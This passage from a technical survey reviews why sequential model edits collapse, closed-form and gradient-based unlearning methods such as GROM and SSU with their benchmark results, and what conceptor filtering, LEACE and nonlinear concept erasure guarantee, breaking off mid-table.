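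This test rules out total length as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that dominant directions have a special role. For a random weight perturbation of fixed length, the expected squared change in the output is proportional to the average activation energy per direction in the perturbed group. If ordinary activations are strongest along the dominant directions, perturbing the weights along those directions changes the output most, which would be the same leakage as before, caused by changing the weights instead of the activations.

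The timing also fits this explanation poorly. Over 20 rounds of 100 MEMIT edits, performance deteriorated rapidly after round 10, but the dominant subspace's similarity to the original dropped sharply only after about round 15, although individual singular directions rotated more gradually. The proposed remedy, REVIVE, deletes any part of an update that involves a dominant input or output direction. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, it raised MEMIT's success rate on ZsRE from 0.08% to 83%.

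Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, attribute collapse to a feedback loop in the length of W. In the simplest version of the method, with C equal to the identity, an edit replaces the old value for one key with a new one, and

‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²)/‖k‖²

They find that longer weights lead the optimizer to produce longer new values, which lengthen the weights further. If the squared length grows by 0.1% per edit, it increases about 7-fold over 2,000 edits and 22,000-fold over 10,000. Their measurements on Llama-3 and GPT-J fit exponential growth well.

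However, growth doesn't seem to continue at a constant rate over longer sequences of edits. Zhang and colleagues report that the norm of one GPT-J matrix under MEMIT rose 53-fold over the first 2,000 edits, from 106 to 5,590, but grew less than fourfold over the next 8,000. The feedback loop may describe the approach to collapse better than what happens afterward.

The proposed remedy rescales each new value to a typical length from the unedited model. On Llama-3-8B, this delayed MEMIT's collapse from about 400 edits to 1,500. AlphaEdit collapsed after about 4,000 edits without rescaling, but with rescaling it did not collapse during the full sequence of 20,877 edits. MEMIT's eventual collapse suggests that controlling the length of new values isn't enough without some control over direction.

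*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes poor scaling early in the sequence. It studies editors that standardize gradients using a running mean and variance, then compute each update by ridge regression. The estimates of mean and variance improve as edits accumulate, so early edits can help later ones. Edits in the second half of a sequence went better when the editor had already made those in the first half than when it started in the middle. Ma and colleagues prove that if the gradient distribution changes more and more slowly, updates stay bounded and unrelated updates become nearly perpendicular on average.

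Their editor, StableEdit, adds a warm-up stage and uses the full covariance instead of separate variances. After 500,000 edits, Llama-3-8B was right on 72% of the edited facts, up from 25% before editing. The cosine between consecutive updates to GPT-J was close to zero, which fits the theory. But a shared component that gives an average cosine of 0.01 would be hard to detect this way, and over 500,000 edits it would add up to more than the independent part.

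They also report that removing normalization from StableEdit causes a collapse. But on Mistral-7B, the success rate without normalization was 39.13%, almost identical to the unedited model's 39.14%, so the updates were probably too small to have any effect. This shows that the editor needs normalization to make its edits, but not that normalization prevents damage.

### Experiments that could tell them apart

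These explanations may describe different parts of the same process. A leak changes later activations, and longer values produce longer updates, which leak more. REVIVE was designed to protect directions, but it also kept the GPT-J matrix's norm at 163 after 10,000 edits, compared with 20,947 for MEMIT alone. Researchers therefore can't infer where the process began from where a successful remedy interrupts it.

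The published scores are also hard to compare. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit scored 0% in BetaEdit's experiments, which made one edit at a time, and 66.8% in EvoEdit's, which used batches of 100. The scoring also seems to differ. In the norm-anchoring experiments, collapsed editors score close to 50%, which is about what a broken model would score if an edit counted as successful whenever the new answer was more likely than the old one.

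A fair comparison would use the same edits, batch size and scoring throughout. To test the role of length, researchers could compare ordinary and norm-anchored editing when their total weight changes are equally long, rather than after the same number of edits. If length explains the damage, the models should be about equally damaged. To test whether dominant singular directions are special, researchers could perturb W inside and outside the dominant subspace, matching the perturbations by how much they change the outputs on K₀. If leakage explains the damage, it should be similar in both cases, but if REVIVE's explanation is right, perturbations inside the dominant subspace should do more damage.

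The order of failures would also help identify the cause. If the main problem is that the projector ignores past edits, the model should lose early edits before its general abilities decline. If the problem is leakage into K₀, general abilities should decline early, even if the team protects every past edit. For normalization, researchers could run the early edits only to collect gradient statistics, without changing the weights. If later edits benefit just as much, better scaling explains the effect. If they don't, the earlier weight changes themselves must have helped.

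## How selectively can a closed-form edit make a model forget?

Editors such as MEMIT and AlphaEdit need each fact as a separate item with a subject and an answer. Unlearning requests often cover plain text instead, such as a set of news articles, and most methods handle them by training the model further. *GROM* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) calculates the weight change directly from a least-squares formula. It runs the model on the forget and retain sets but computes no gradients.

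### The GROM formula

GROM usually edits the matrix W through which a feed-forward block writes to the residual stream. It records the keys (the inputs to W) at each token position. The s forget keys form the columns of X_f and the r retain keys form the columns of X_r. The user also chooses a matrix D, whose columns list the wanted change in W's output at each forget position. GROM then finds the update P that minimizes

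(w_r/r)‖PX_r‖² + (w_f/s)‖PX_f − D‖² + μ‖P‖²

The first term penalizes changes on the retain set, the second penalizes missing the target, and the third keeps the edit small. The unique solution is

P = (w_f/s) D X_fᵀ A⁻¹, where A = (w_r/r)X_rX_rᵀ + (w_f/s)X_fX_fᵀ + μI

Setting D = −WX_f and μ = 0 gives the forget-and-retain update derived earlier, with ρ = w_r/w_f. When μ > 0, A is invertible even if the retain keys do not span the whole key space.

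Suppose keys have two components, and the retain keys have an average energy of 1 in the first and none in the second. Let w_f = 1, w_r = 100 and μ = 0.1. A single forget key at (1, 0) gets 1% of its requested change d, because the retain keys lie in the same direction. A forget key at (1, 1) gets 91%, almost entirely through the second component. This second edit changes the output for retain keys at (1, 0) by less than 0.1% of d. But it changes the output for a harmless input at (1, 0.5), which is missing from the retain set, by almost half of d.

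The theorem guarantees that no other P gives a lower value of this objective for the chosen keys, targets and weights. It doesn't limit how much the retain outputs change, and it applies to only one matrix at a time. Like MEMIT, GROM often edits several layers in sequence, so the combined updates may not be optimal even under GROM's objective.

### Targets and layers

The formula works for any D, so the choice of D determines what "forgetting" means. For benchmarks that examine the text a model generates, Batorski and colleagues use token suppression. At each forget position, D pushes the output a distance βα away from the direction that raises the next token's logit, where β sets the strength of the edit. The weight α is 1 minus the ratio of that token's frequency in the retain set to its frequency in the forget set, or 0 if that is negative. A name found only in the forget set gets α =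 1, while "the" gets a value near 0.

Suppressing words has little effect on multiple-choice tests because the answer is a letter. For these tests, the edit instead sets every column of D to the same random vector, so inputs resembling the forget set push the layer's output in a meaningless direction.

For token suppression, GROM scores each layer by how much its output directly raises the logits of forget-specific tokens, minus the same quantity for retain tokens. It then edits the run of consecutive layers with the highest average score. On TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, this method selected the last five layers of a small Llama model. Editing them gave a combined forgetting and utility score of 0.747, compared with 0.705 for five layers picked at random and 0.492 for the first five.

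### How much one example contributes

An explicit formula for P also makes it possible to calculate how P would change without example i. Let Cᵢ hold that example's keys and Dᵢ its targets. In a form equivalent to the one Batorski and colleagues give, the difference is

P − P₋ᵢ = (w_f/s)(Dᵢ − PCᵢ)Mᵢ⁻¹CᵢᵀA⁻¹, where Mᵢ = I − (w_f/s)CᵢᵀA⁻¹Cᵢ

Dᵢ − PCᵢ is the part of the requested change that the edit does not produce. Multiplying by Mᵢ⁻¹ gives the part that would be missing if the example had been left out. An example therefore has no influence if the other examples produce the change requested for it. The calculation reuses A⁻¹ and inverts only Mᵢ, which has one row per token in the example. It is exact if the weight on each remaining token stays at w_f/s.

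On TOFU, the most influential example accounted for a change equal to 4.2% of the length of P when there were 400 examples, and 17.3% when there were 40. Batorski and colleagues suggest using the formula to audit deletion requests, but it measures what an example contributed to the edit, not what the model originally learned from it. In their data, an example's influence on the edit had a correlation below 0.1 in magnitude with how well the original model remembered the answer.

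### Results on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

The table shows results for removing 5% of the authors in TOFU from Llama 2 7B. Forgetting is the average of three scores, based on how closely the model's answers match the original answers, the probability it assigns to them, and how much of them it can complete from their opening words. Utility combines nine measures on the retained authors, real authors and world facts. GradDiff and SimNPO are gradient-based methods.

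| Method | Forgetting | Utility | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.03 | 0.62 | – |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.80 | 0.62 | – |
| GradDiff | 0.99 | 0.56 | 2.4 |
| SimNPO | 0.88 | 0.58 | 2.6 |
| MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.6 |
| GROM | 0.97 | 0.62 | 1.8 |

GROM has the best combination of the two scores, but a higher forgetting score isn't always better. A model retrained without the data is the ideal result, yet it scores only 0.80 on forgetting because its guesses share some words with the right answers. The average of forgetting and utility is 0.79 for GROM and 0.71 for the retrained model, so a model can get a better average by scoring higher on forgetting than one that never saw the data.

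MUSE has a News version, based on BBC articles, and a Books version, which uses the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and a fan wiki as the retain set. Scores in the next table are out of 100.

| | Original | Retrained | SimNPO | GROM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News: verbatim recall | 58.3 | 20.8 | 2.3 | 15.7 |
| News: forget-set knowledge | 62.9 | 33.3 | 44.8 | 24.0 |
| News: retain-set knowledge | 54.3 | 53.8 | 39.7 | 26.4 |
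| Books: verbatim recall | 99.6 | 14.3 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Books: forget-set knowledge | 58.3 | 28.9 | 0 | 36.9 |
| Books: retain-set knowledge | 67.0 | 74.5 | 48.3 | 65.6 |

On News, GROM lost half of the retain-set knowledge, more than SimNPO did. On Books, it preserved nearly all of the retain-set knowledge but left more knowledge of the novels than a retrained model would have. Batorski and colleagues set the retain weight w_r to 10 for News and 80 for Books, which may explain part of this difference.

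GROM has the highest combined score of any unlearning method on both versions. Its lead over SimNPO depends on a privacy test of whether an attacker can tell the forget texts from unseen ones, where GROM came very close to the retrained model. Without that test, SimNPO would lead by 58.0 to 53.3 on News and 74.1 to 73.0 on Books. GROM took about 20 seconds on each version, compared with 36 and 54 minutes for SimNPO.

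WMDP tests hazardous knowledge through multiple-choice questions. On its biology questions, GROM lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 73% to 29% (guessing would give 25%). Accuracy on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, fell from 65% to 55%. The best gradient-based method on this measure, NPO, reached 27% on the hazardous questions and 51% on MMLU. GROM was therefore more selective than its competitors, but its ten-point drop on MMLU is still large.

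Further tests on TOFU, this time removing 10% of the authors, show how the trade-off between forgetting and utility changes with strength. Raising β from 0 to 45 increased forgetting from 0.20 to 0.87 with no measurable loss of utility. Raising it to 130 increased forgetting only to 0.96, while utility fell from 0.60 to 0.40. Like a steering coefficient, β only rescales P within one layer, whereas the retain weight w_r also changes P's direction, but the two had similar effects near the chosen setting. Raising β from 65 to 90 gave forgetting of 0.94 and utility of 0.53, and halving w_r gave 0.94 and 0.51.

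### Suppressing an answer and removing the knowledge

Batorski and colleagues argue that GROM removes content from the weights instead of hiding it. Their evidence comes from quantization, which rounds weights to save memory. Rounding to 4 bits raised SimNPO's verbatim recall on Books from 0 to 72.5, but GROM's only from 2.4 to 2.9.

Surviving rounding is a practical advantage, but it is weak evidence that an edit removed knowledge. If the allowed weight values are 0.01 apart, rounding usually cancels a change of 0.001 but not one of 0.02, whatever the change does. A large enough edit can therefore survive rounding even if it only blocks an answer.

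On ZsRE, a benchmark of factual questions, GROM edited only the final matrix, which converts activations into logits. When it removed 50 facts from Llama-3.1-8B, the rate at which the model still predicted the original answers fell from 40% to 4%, while the best competing editor only lowered it to 33%. Accuracy on neighbouring questions stayed at about 30%. But for any given input, the edit left every activation before the final matrix unchanged, so a linear probe that could read a fact from those activations before the edit could still read it afterwards.

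Edits to feed-forward layers might remove more, but the TOFU and MUSE edits changed only late layers. Batorski and colleagues tried to recover forgotten content only by rounding. For hazardous knowledge, a better test would be to fine-tune the edited model on a few related examples and see whether it regains the knowledge faster than a model without it could learn it.

### Truncating the update instead of the inverse

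Another approach keeps gradient-based training but filters each step. In *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) propose Spectral Saliency Unlearning (SSU), which computes the gradient of a combined loss for forgetting and retention, takes the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix's gradient, and drops the weakest components.

This resembles truncated singular value decomposition, but the reason for truncating is different. A gradient step doesn't divide by singular values, so its weak components don't magnify noise, and keeping them would change the weights only slightly.

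Bai and colleagues argue that these components often reflect a conflict between forgetting and retention. The gradient G is the sum of a forgetting part G_f and a retaining part G_r. For an input direction v with singular value σ,

σ² = ‖G_f v‖² + ‖G_r v‖² + 2(G_f v)ᵀ(G_r v)

If σ is small but G_f v and G_r v are both large, the two parts must nearly cancel. If σ ≤ ε(‖G_f v‖ + ‖G_r v‖) with ε < 1/√2, the cosine between them is at most 2ε² − 1, which is −0.98 for ε = 0.1. For example, if the forgetting part is 1 and the retaining part is −0.9, they sum to 0.1. A small step then improves forgetting but worsens the retain loss by 90% as much.

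The singular value can also be misleading. Parts of 30 and −27 add up to 3, so SSU might keep that direction even though the trade-off is just as bad. SSU might also drop a direction that would help with both goals, because parts of 0.1 and 0.1 add up to 0.2. Bai and colleagues' comparison between directions rules out such cases by assuming that each part has similar strength in every direction.

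In an image-classification test that removed half of the CIFAR-10 training images, adding SSU to SalUn reduced the average gap from a retrained model across four measures from 3.91 to 3.21 percentage points. SalUn updates only the weights most important for forgetting. The improvement came from stronger forgetting and a better match on a privacy test. But accuracy on retained images fell from 97.4% to 94.9%, compared with 100% for the retrained model, although the theory suggests that truncation should protect retention. The results for image generators fit the theory better. Across five removed classes, SSU improved a standard measure of image quality on the other classes by an average of 23.6%.

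The gains in language models were small. On TOFU with Llama 2 7B, SSU raised the average of utility and forgetting by 0.0125 across six settings, but lowered it from 0.8391 to 0.8342 in one. SSU used spectral truncation only in the attention layers, where it kept the top 20% of components. It used masks that select individual weights in the other layers, so these results don't isolate the effect of truncation.

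### Why similar examples suffer most

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, studied where unlearning damages a model. They compared each unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set, since retraining also changes some predictions.

Their simplest case is linear regression. To forget one example with features x_f, gradient ascent repeatedly changes the weights to increase the model's error on it. Every step moves the weights along x_f, so the prediction for another example x_q changes in proportion to the overlap x_qᵀx_f. With many training examples, the expected squared error on x_q exceeds that of the retrained model by about

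τ²(x_qᵀx_f)² [((1 + 2η‖x_f‖²)ᵀ − 1)/‖x_f‖²]²

where τ² is the noise variance, η the step size, and the exponent T outside the inner brackets the number of steps. If all the feature vectors have length 1, an example with a cosine of 0.9 to the forgotten one suffers 81 times as much damage as an example with a cosine of 0.1. The damage also grows exponentially with T. With η = 0.05, going from 20 steps to 40 makes it about 60 times as large. Landweber iteration settles down as it continues, but gradient ascent here has no stable end point, so early stopping is essential.

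Assigning random labels to the forgotten examples causes a similar problem in logistic regression. The damage to the prediction for an input x_q depends on how much of x_q lies in the space spanned by the forgotten examples. Further training on the retain set can fully repair predictions on the retained examples, but predictions on new inputs that overlap with the forgotten ones may still be wrong.

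### Damage that averages hide

Dolgova and Stich tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, by removing half of the training images of couches. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Forgotten couches | All retained images | Retained couches | New couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 47.4 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 49.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.6 | 98.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 |
| Influence unlearning | 70.6 | 99.6 | 74.6 | 32.0 |
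| Random labels | 73.2 | 94.6 | 88.2 | 50.2 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 53.4 | 99.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 |

Influence unlearning, which estimates how the weights would differ without the forgotten data, lost only 0.3 points of accuracy on all retained images but 25 points on retained couches. Retained couches make up about 0.5% of the retain set, so misclassifying all of them would lower overall accuracy by only half a point. Influence unlearning and gradient ascent both damaged accuracy on similar images and still forgot too little, recognising the forgotten couches more often than the retrained model did.

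Dolgova and Stich's remedy, Local Teacher Distillation, trains a small network on the 1,000 retained images most similar to the forget set, then uses its predictions as targets for the forgotten images. Unlike random labels, these targets approximate what a retrained model would predict. Training the small network on randomly chosen images instead reduced accuracy on the forgotten couches to 20%, below the retrained model's 47.4%.

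The remedy reduces the damage without eliminating it. When Batorski and colleagues removed 90% of the couch images, accuracy on the remaining ones was 75.6%, compared with 98.8% after retraining. All these experiments used image classifiers. GROM's formula would also allow targets based on a local teacher, but they did not test any.

Some evidence from language models points the same way. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that unlearning removed more of the original answers for retained examples closer to the forget set, and proposes sampling these examples more often during unlearning. On WMDP, *RA²* (2026) found that unlearned models could keep their MMLU scores but fail at harmless tasks when the prompt mentioned something related to the forgotten subject. *PreUnlearn* (2026) cites earlier work in which MMLU and TruthfulQA missed side effects of unlearning.

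GROM's TOFU results have a similar problem. When GROM removed 5% of the authors, utility stayed at 0.62, but the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.98 to 0.83 for retained authors and from 0.93 to 0.72 for real authors. Other measures rose enough to compensate. Utility is a harmonic mean, which gives small values more weight, so a rise from 0.44 to 0.49 in the probability measure for real authors offset about three-quarters of their 0.21 drop in answer overlap.

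A team could check for this by reporting results separately for inputs at different distances from the forget set, including inputs not used in the unlearning. It should also check that the model knows the material it is supposed to forget. In *Confess What You Know* (2026), forget requests that included material the model had never memorized caused severe damage, and most of the harm to the retain set came from that material.

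## What does filtering or erasing a concept from activations guarantee?

After a model is edited to stop giving an answer, a probe may still be able to recover that answer from its activations. Concept erasure changes the activations directly, and how much it guarantees depends on which classifiers it must prevent from detecting the concept. Blocking a probe trained before the erasure is easy, blocking a new linear probe is harder, and blocking a new nonlinear classifier is harder still.

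### Conceptors

Conceptors give the weakest guarantee, because they shrink parts of an activation without deleting any. A conceptor is the matrix C that minimizes the average, over a sample of activations h, of

‖h − Ch‖² + α⁻²‖C‖²

The first term makes C reproduce the activations and the second keeps C small. If R is the average of hhᵀ over the sample, the solution is

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

This is a Tikhonov filter applied to the activations. If the sample has average energy s along a principal direction, C keeps the fraction s/(s + α⁻²) of any activation's component in that direction. The aperture α sets the cut-off. At α = 0.1, C keeps 99% of the component where s = 10,000, half where s = 100, and 1% where s = 1.

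*Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (Postmus and Abreu, 2024) steers two older language models by multiplying their activations by βC, where C is the conceptor matrix and β is a constant gain. The tasks had one-word answers, such as a country's capital or a word's opposite. On capitals, GPT-J was right 81.6% of the time with a conceptor, 32.0% with an added steering vector, and 63.9% with an added vector from which a general average had been subtracted. Each figure is the best across all layers and settings tried, which favours conceptors somewhat because they have two settings to tune and addition has one.

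The evidence on broader behaviours is mixed. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-2-2B was tested for sentiment on 500 new prompts. The steered answer scored higher than the unsteered one 68% of the time with conceptors, compared with 56% for two additive methods. On political leaning and depressive language, conceptors reached only 53% and 54%. These results don't show how conceptors would do against ordinary steering, because the additive methods averaged over both ends of each scale, such as positive and negative sentiment, whereas an ordinary steering vector takes the difference between them.

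Conceptors also produced fewer runaway answers than plain addition. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues count a setting as runaway if its answers average more than twice the normal length. That was the case in 58% of settings with plain addition, 38% when they replaced the activation with Ch times a gain, and 13% when they mixed Ch with the original activation. At an aperture of 10, the Gemma conceptors were close to hard projections onto the span of their 200 training sentences. If the steering tests used similar apertures, replacement would have discarded nearly everything outside that span, which may explain why mixing led to fewer runaway answers.

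Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, got worse results with conceptors on three models and three datasets. Even at the best strength, conceptors raised the rate of honest answers by only 4.0 percentage points on average. The rank correlation between strength and effect was −0.23, so stronger settings were slightly more likely to move behaviour the wrong way. Conceptors were a baseline for the paper's own method, and ordinary steering vectors also had a slightly negative correlation (−0.12).

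### Why a new probe can undo a filter

To suppress a concept, researchers use the complement I − C, which multiplies each component by 1/(1 + α²s). This factor is small when s is large, but it never reaches zero at a finite aperture, so I − C has an inverse. A probe with weights (I − C)⁻¹w on the filtered activations therefore gives exactly the same scores as a probe with weights w on the original ones. A component that the filter shrinks to a tenth of its size needs a weight ten times as large.

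Undoing the filter is an inverse problem. If the filter scales a component by a very small factor, undoing it magnifies any noise or rounding error added after filtering. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights may also miss the signal. Strong filtering can therefore make a concept hard to read in practice, but the algebra doesn't guarantee this.

### Testing what the conceptor contributes

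Researchers often combine the complement with a centre and a gain, replacing h with

m + β(I − C)(h − m)

Here m is the average activation when the model shows the trait, and C is computed from the deviations from m. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) asked which part of this formula changes behaviour. They fitted the formula to seven traits, including sycophancy, hallucination and humour, in three models with up to 8 billion parameters.

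The full formula, meant to filter out a trait, multiplies a deviation from the trait's average m by β/(1 + α²s). The maps used β = 2 and α = 0.05, a setting that Postmus and Abreu had used on GPT-J. At these values, deviations along a direction shrink only if the variance s in that direction is above 400. The largest variance in any of the 21 fits was about 82, so every map amplified deviations in every direction, by a factor of between 1.66 and 2.

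A larger aperture only partly changes this. At α = 0.1, all 21 maps still enlarged deviations in every direction. At α = 0.2, four of them shrank deviations in at least one direction, and at α = 2 all of them did. But each fit used only 100 activations in a space of at least 1,536 dimensions, so the sample doesn't vary along many directions. Along those directions, s is zero and the map doubles the deviation at any aperture.

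To isolate C's effect, Razdan and Balamurugan compared the full map with m + 2(h − m), which has the same centre and gain but no filter. This control equals h + (h − m), so it pushes each activation directly away from the trait's average, m. On new activations, including C changed that push by only 0.09% to 7.8% of its length.

They then generated 480 pairs of responses, one with C and one without, covering four traits in each of the three models. An AI grader scored each response for the trait from 0 to 100. Across the 12 combinations of model and trait, the average effect of C ranged from −4.75 to +5.25 points, and all 12 confidence intervals included zero. The test therefore found no consistent effect of C on suppression, but the intervals are too wide to rule one out. For sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B, the interval ran from −13 to +2. Results from small samples also depended on the grader.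 On five pairs from the smallest model, C raised sycophancy by 18 points according to one grader and lowered it by 10 according to another.

Even so, 285 of the 480 pairs had different texts. A tiny change in activations can alter one sampled token, and every later token then depends on it. Anyone who checked only whether the text had changed would have overestimated the filter's effect.

These results apply to one aperture, and Razdan and Balamurugan did not repeat the paired test at apertures where C makes a large difference. Their control would be useful for conceptor steering in general, because βC also combines a filter with a gain, and comparing it with an unsteered model or a steering vector can't separate the two effects.

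### LEACE and the theorem of equal means

*LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, which gives a guarantee against every new linear probe. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the underlying theorem for a concept with two classes. No linear probe can have a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, if and only if both classes have the same mean activation. Convex losses include squared error and the logistic loss, which cover most linear probes in practice.

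If both classes have the same mean activation μ, no linear probe can beat a constant guess under a convex loss. A probe that gives activation h the score wᵀh + c has an average score of wᵀμ + c in both classes. By Jensen's inequality, its average loss over each class is at least the loss at that average score, so replacing every score with the constant wᵀμ + c can't raise the loss. If the means differ, the class label covaries with some direction in activation space, so a least-squares fit with a small slope along that direction beats any constant.

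The theorem limits average loss but doesn't limit accuracy. Suppose honest activations are −1 two-thirds of the time and 2 otherwise, while dishonest ones are 1 two-thirds of the time and −2 otherwise. Both classes average zero, but classifying negative values as honest and positive values as dishonest is right 67% of the time. Training a probe on a convex loss wouldn't find this threshold, because a constant score has the lowest loss.

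### The smallest change that equalizes the means

Many transformations equalize the means, and LEACE picks the one that moves the activations least. Let Δ be the difference between the class means and Σ the covariance of all the activations. For two classes, LEACE replaces h with

h − Δ · ΔᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ)

The edit measures each activation along Σ⁻¹Δ and subtracts the corresponding amount along Δ. This maps Δ, the difference between the class means, to zero, so the means become equal.

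For example, suppose the classes differ only in the first of two coordinates, and the first coordinate tends to rise by half a unit for each unit of the second. Projecting out Δ sets the first coordinate to a constant. LEACE sets it to the value predicted from the second coordinate, which is the same on average in both classes. If the coordinates have variances of 1 and 2, the average squared change is 1 for the projection and 0.5 for LEACE.

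In general-form regularization, the best intervention depends on how the team weights different directions. LEACE avoids this choice because its edit has the smallest average squared change under every fixed weighting. Whichever axes one uses, each coordinate of the edited activation is the solution to a separate least-squares problem, so minimizing the change in one coordinate doesn't increase the change in another. This result holds only for fixed weightings, but the effect of a given change on the model's output depends on the activation, and some weightings, such as FishBack's metric, vary from prompt to prompt.

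Before LEACE, a common method was iterative null-space projection (INLP), which removes one probe's direction after another. Razdan and Balamurugan compared both methods with conceptors by training new probes to tell whether the model had been instructed to show a trait or its opposite. The table shows averages over three models and seven traits. Chance accuracy is 0.5, and the last column gives the squared change as a percentage of the activations' total variance.

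| Edit | New probe's accuracy | Change to activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.893 | 0% |
| Conceptor complement | 0.893 | 0.1% |
| One random direction removed | 0.893 | 2.1% |
| INLP, 1 direction | 0.829 | 7.9% |
| INLP, 20 directions | 0.669 | 55.1% |
| LEACE | 0.663 | 7.9% |

LEACE reached about the same accuracy as 20 rounds of INLP while changing the activations one-seventh as much. The result for the conceptor complement is weak evidence that a new probe would succeed, because with α = 0.05 and a gain of 1 the filter barely changed the activations. The proof that I − C is invertible is a better reason to expect success.

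### From the fitted sample to new data

In these tests, accuracy after LEACE was well above chance. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because LEACE equalizes the means only on the data used to compute it. On new data, the estimated Δ differs from the true one, and a new probe can use the difference.

The size of this error depends on the number of dimensions relative to the number of examples. Suppose every direction has a variance of 1. With 60 examples per class in 1,536 dimensions, the error in Δ has a typical length of √(1,536 × 2/60), or about 7.2. Razdan and Balamurugan had 60 examples per class for the smallest of their three models. With 46,500 examples per class in 768 dimensions, the typical error is only 0.18.

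The larger sample roughly matches one that He and colleagues used, a set of image embeddings (vectors that a vision model computes) of celebrity faces. They erased attributes such as smiling from the output of four vision models. On the fitted data, a linear probe had an AUC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new faces, the AUC was 0.538 to 0.554, compared with 0.730 after LEACE in the language-model experiments. An audit that tests such a probe only on the fitted data will therefore always pass, whether or not the erasure works on new inputs.

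### Equal means, different shapes

On the same new faces, a small neural network recovered the erased attributes with an AUC of 0.863 to 0.903. Classes with equal means can still differ in many ways that a nonlinear classifier can use. Suppose honest activations are at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and dishonest ones are at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3). Both classes have their mean at the origin, so LEACE would leave every point where it is, even though a circle of radius 2 separates the classes.

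### How much information can survive perfect erasure?

Perfect erasure means the erased activation z is statistically independent of the concept, so no classifier of any kind can predict the concept from z better than by guessing. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that z can then carry no more information about the original activation h than H(h | concept), the uncertainty about h that remains once the concept is known. The information z carries about h is the sum of what z reveals about the concept and what it reveals about h to someone who already knows the concept. Perfect erasure makes the first part zero, and the second can't exceed H(h | concept).

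Suppose there are four equally likely activations, where h₁ and h₂ are honest and h₃ and h₄ are dishonest. Identifying one of the four takes 2 bits, or 1 bit if we already know whether it is honest. Mapping h₁ and h₃ to z₁, and h₂ and h₄ to z₂, keeps that 1 bit and removes all information about honesty.

This example reaches the limit because the two classes have the same set of probabilities, so their activations can be paired exactly. If the two honest activations were equally likely but the dishonest ones had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, no exact pairing would exist, and perfect erasure would need some randomness and lose more information. The proof also assumes finitely many possible activations, none of which occurs in both classes. Real activations are continuous, so the proposed method has to estimate their distributions from a sample.

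The limit concerns only the amount of information, regardless of its meaning. Pairing h₁ with h₄ instead of h₃ would keep as much information, even if h₁ were a polite answer and h₄ a rude one. A newly trained classifier could learn to use such a code, but the later layers of an existing model couldn't, because they were trained on activations in their usual form.

### Measuring the cost of nonlinear erasure

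*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) measures how much useful information practical methods lose. Its method, Obliviator, reduces a score called HSIC, the sum of the squared covariances between nonlinear features of the activation and of the concept. With a suitable choice of features, HSIC is zero only if the activation and the concept are independent. Obliviator alternates between training an encoder to lower this score and selecting features that are uncorrelated with the concept but still carry other information.

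After erasure with the best earlier methods, nonlinear classifiers still identified gender or race 8 to 14 percentage points more often than chance. Obliviator brought them close to chance, but accuracy on a second task, tracked during erasure, fell. The drop was smaller when the method could use labels for that task and larger when the concept and the task were strongly correlated in the sample. It also depended on the model that produced the embeddings. With task labels, erasing gender from DeepSeek's embeddings of short biographies only mildly reduced accuracy at predicting the person's profession.

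Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, take a simpler approach, training an encoder that turns h into z and a decoder that reconstructs h from z and the concept label. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between z and the label. If the decoder can rebuild h exactly, z must contain everything about h that the label doesn't supply. If z is also independent of the label, the information it keeps about h reaches the limit H(h | concept).

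This proof assumes that each activation combines the concept with other content that is independent of it. The assumption fails in the main test, where profession and gender are correlated, though small violations did only a little harm in a simulation. Training also minimizes the loss on a finite sample and may not fully meet both conditions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular trained encoder meets them.

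The new method still performs much better than Obliviator in experiments. On BERT embeddings of the biographies, with gender accuracy reduced to about 56%, close to chance, profession accuracy was 74% with the new method, compared with 56% for Obliviator without profession labels and 61% with them. Much of the profession accuracy lost with Obliviator was therefore due to the method itself rather than an unavoidable link between gender and profession.

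### Leakage within subgroups

Even perfect erasure can leave a concept readable to someone with extra information, which He et al. call conditional leakage. Suppose a task label and the concept are independent coin flips, and the erased activation records only whether they match. The activation is independent of the concept, but anyone who also knows the task label can recover the concept exactly.

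When the concept and the task are correlated, some leakage of this kind is unavoidable. The main example uses 19,237 chest X-rays. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase is whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Of the patients with a tube, 88% had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. Suppose a linear score averages 1 for collapsed lungs and 0 for healthy ones, whether or not there is a tube. It then averages 0.88 for patients with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. LEACE forces these two averages to be equal. To meet this requirement, a linear score must either lose its ability to detect collapsed lungs or score patients with the same diagnosis differently depending on whether they have a tube, which reveals the tube.

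The table gives AUCs on new X-rays. TC-LEACE is a variant that equalizes the means within each diagnosis instead of overall.

| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
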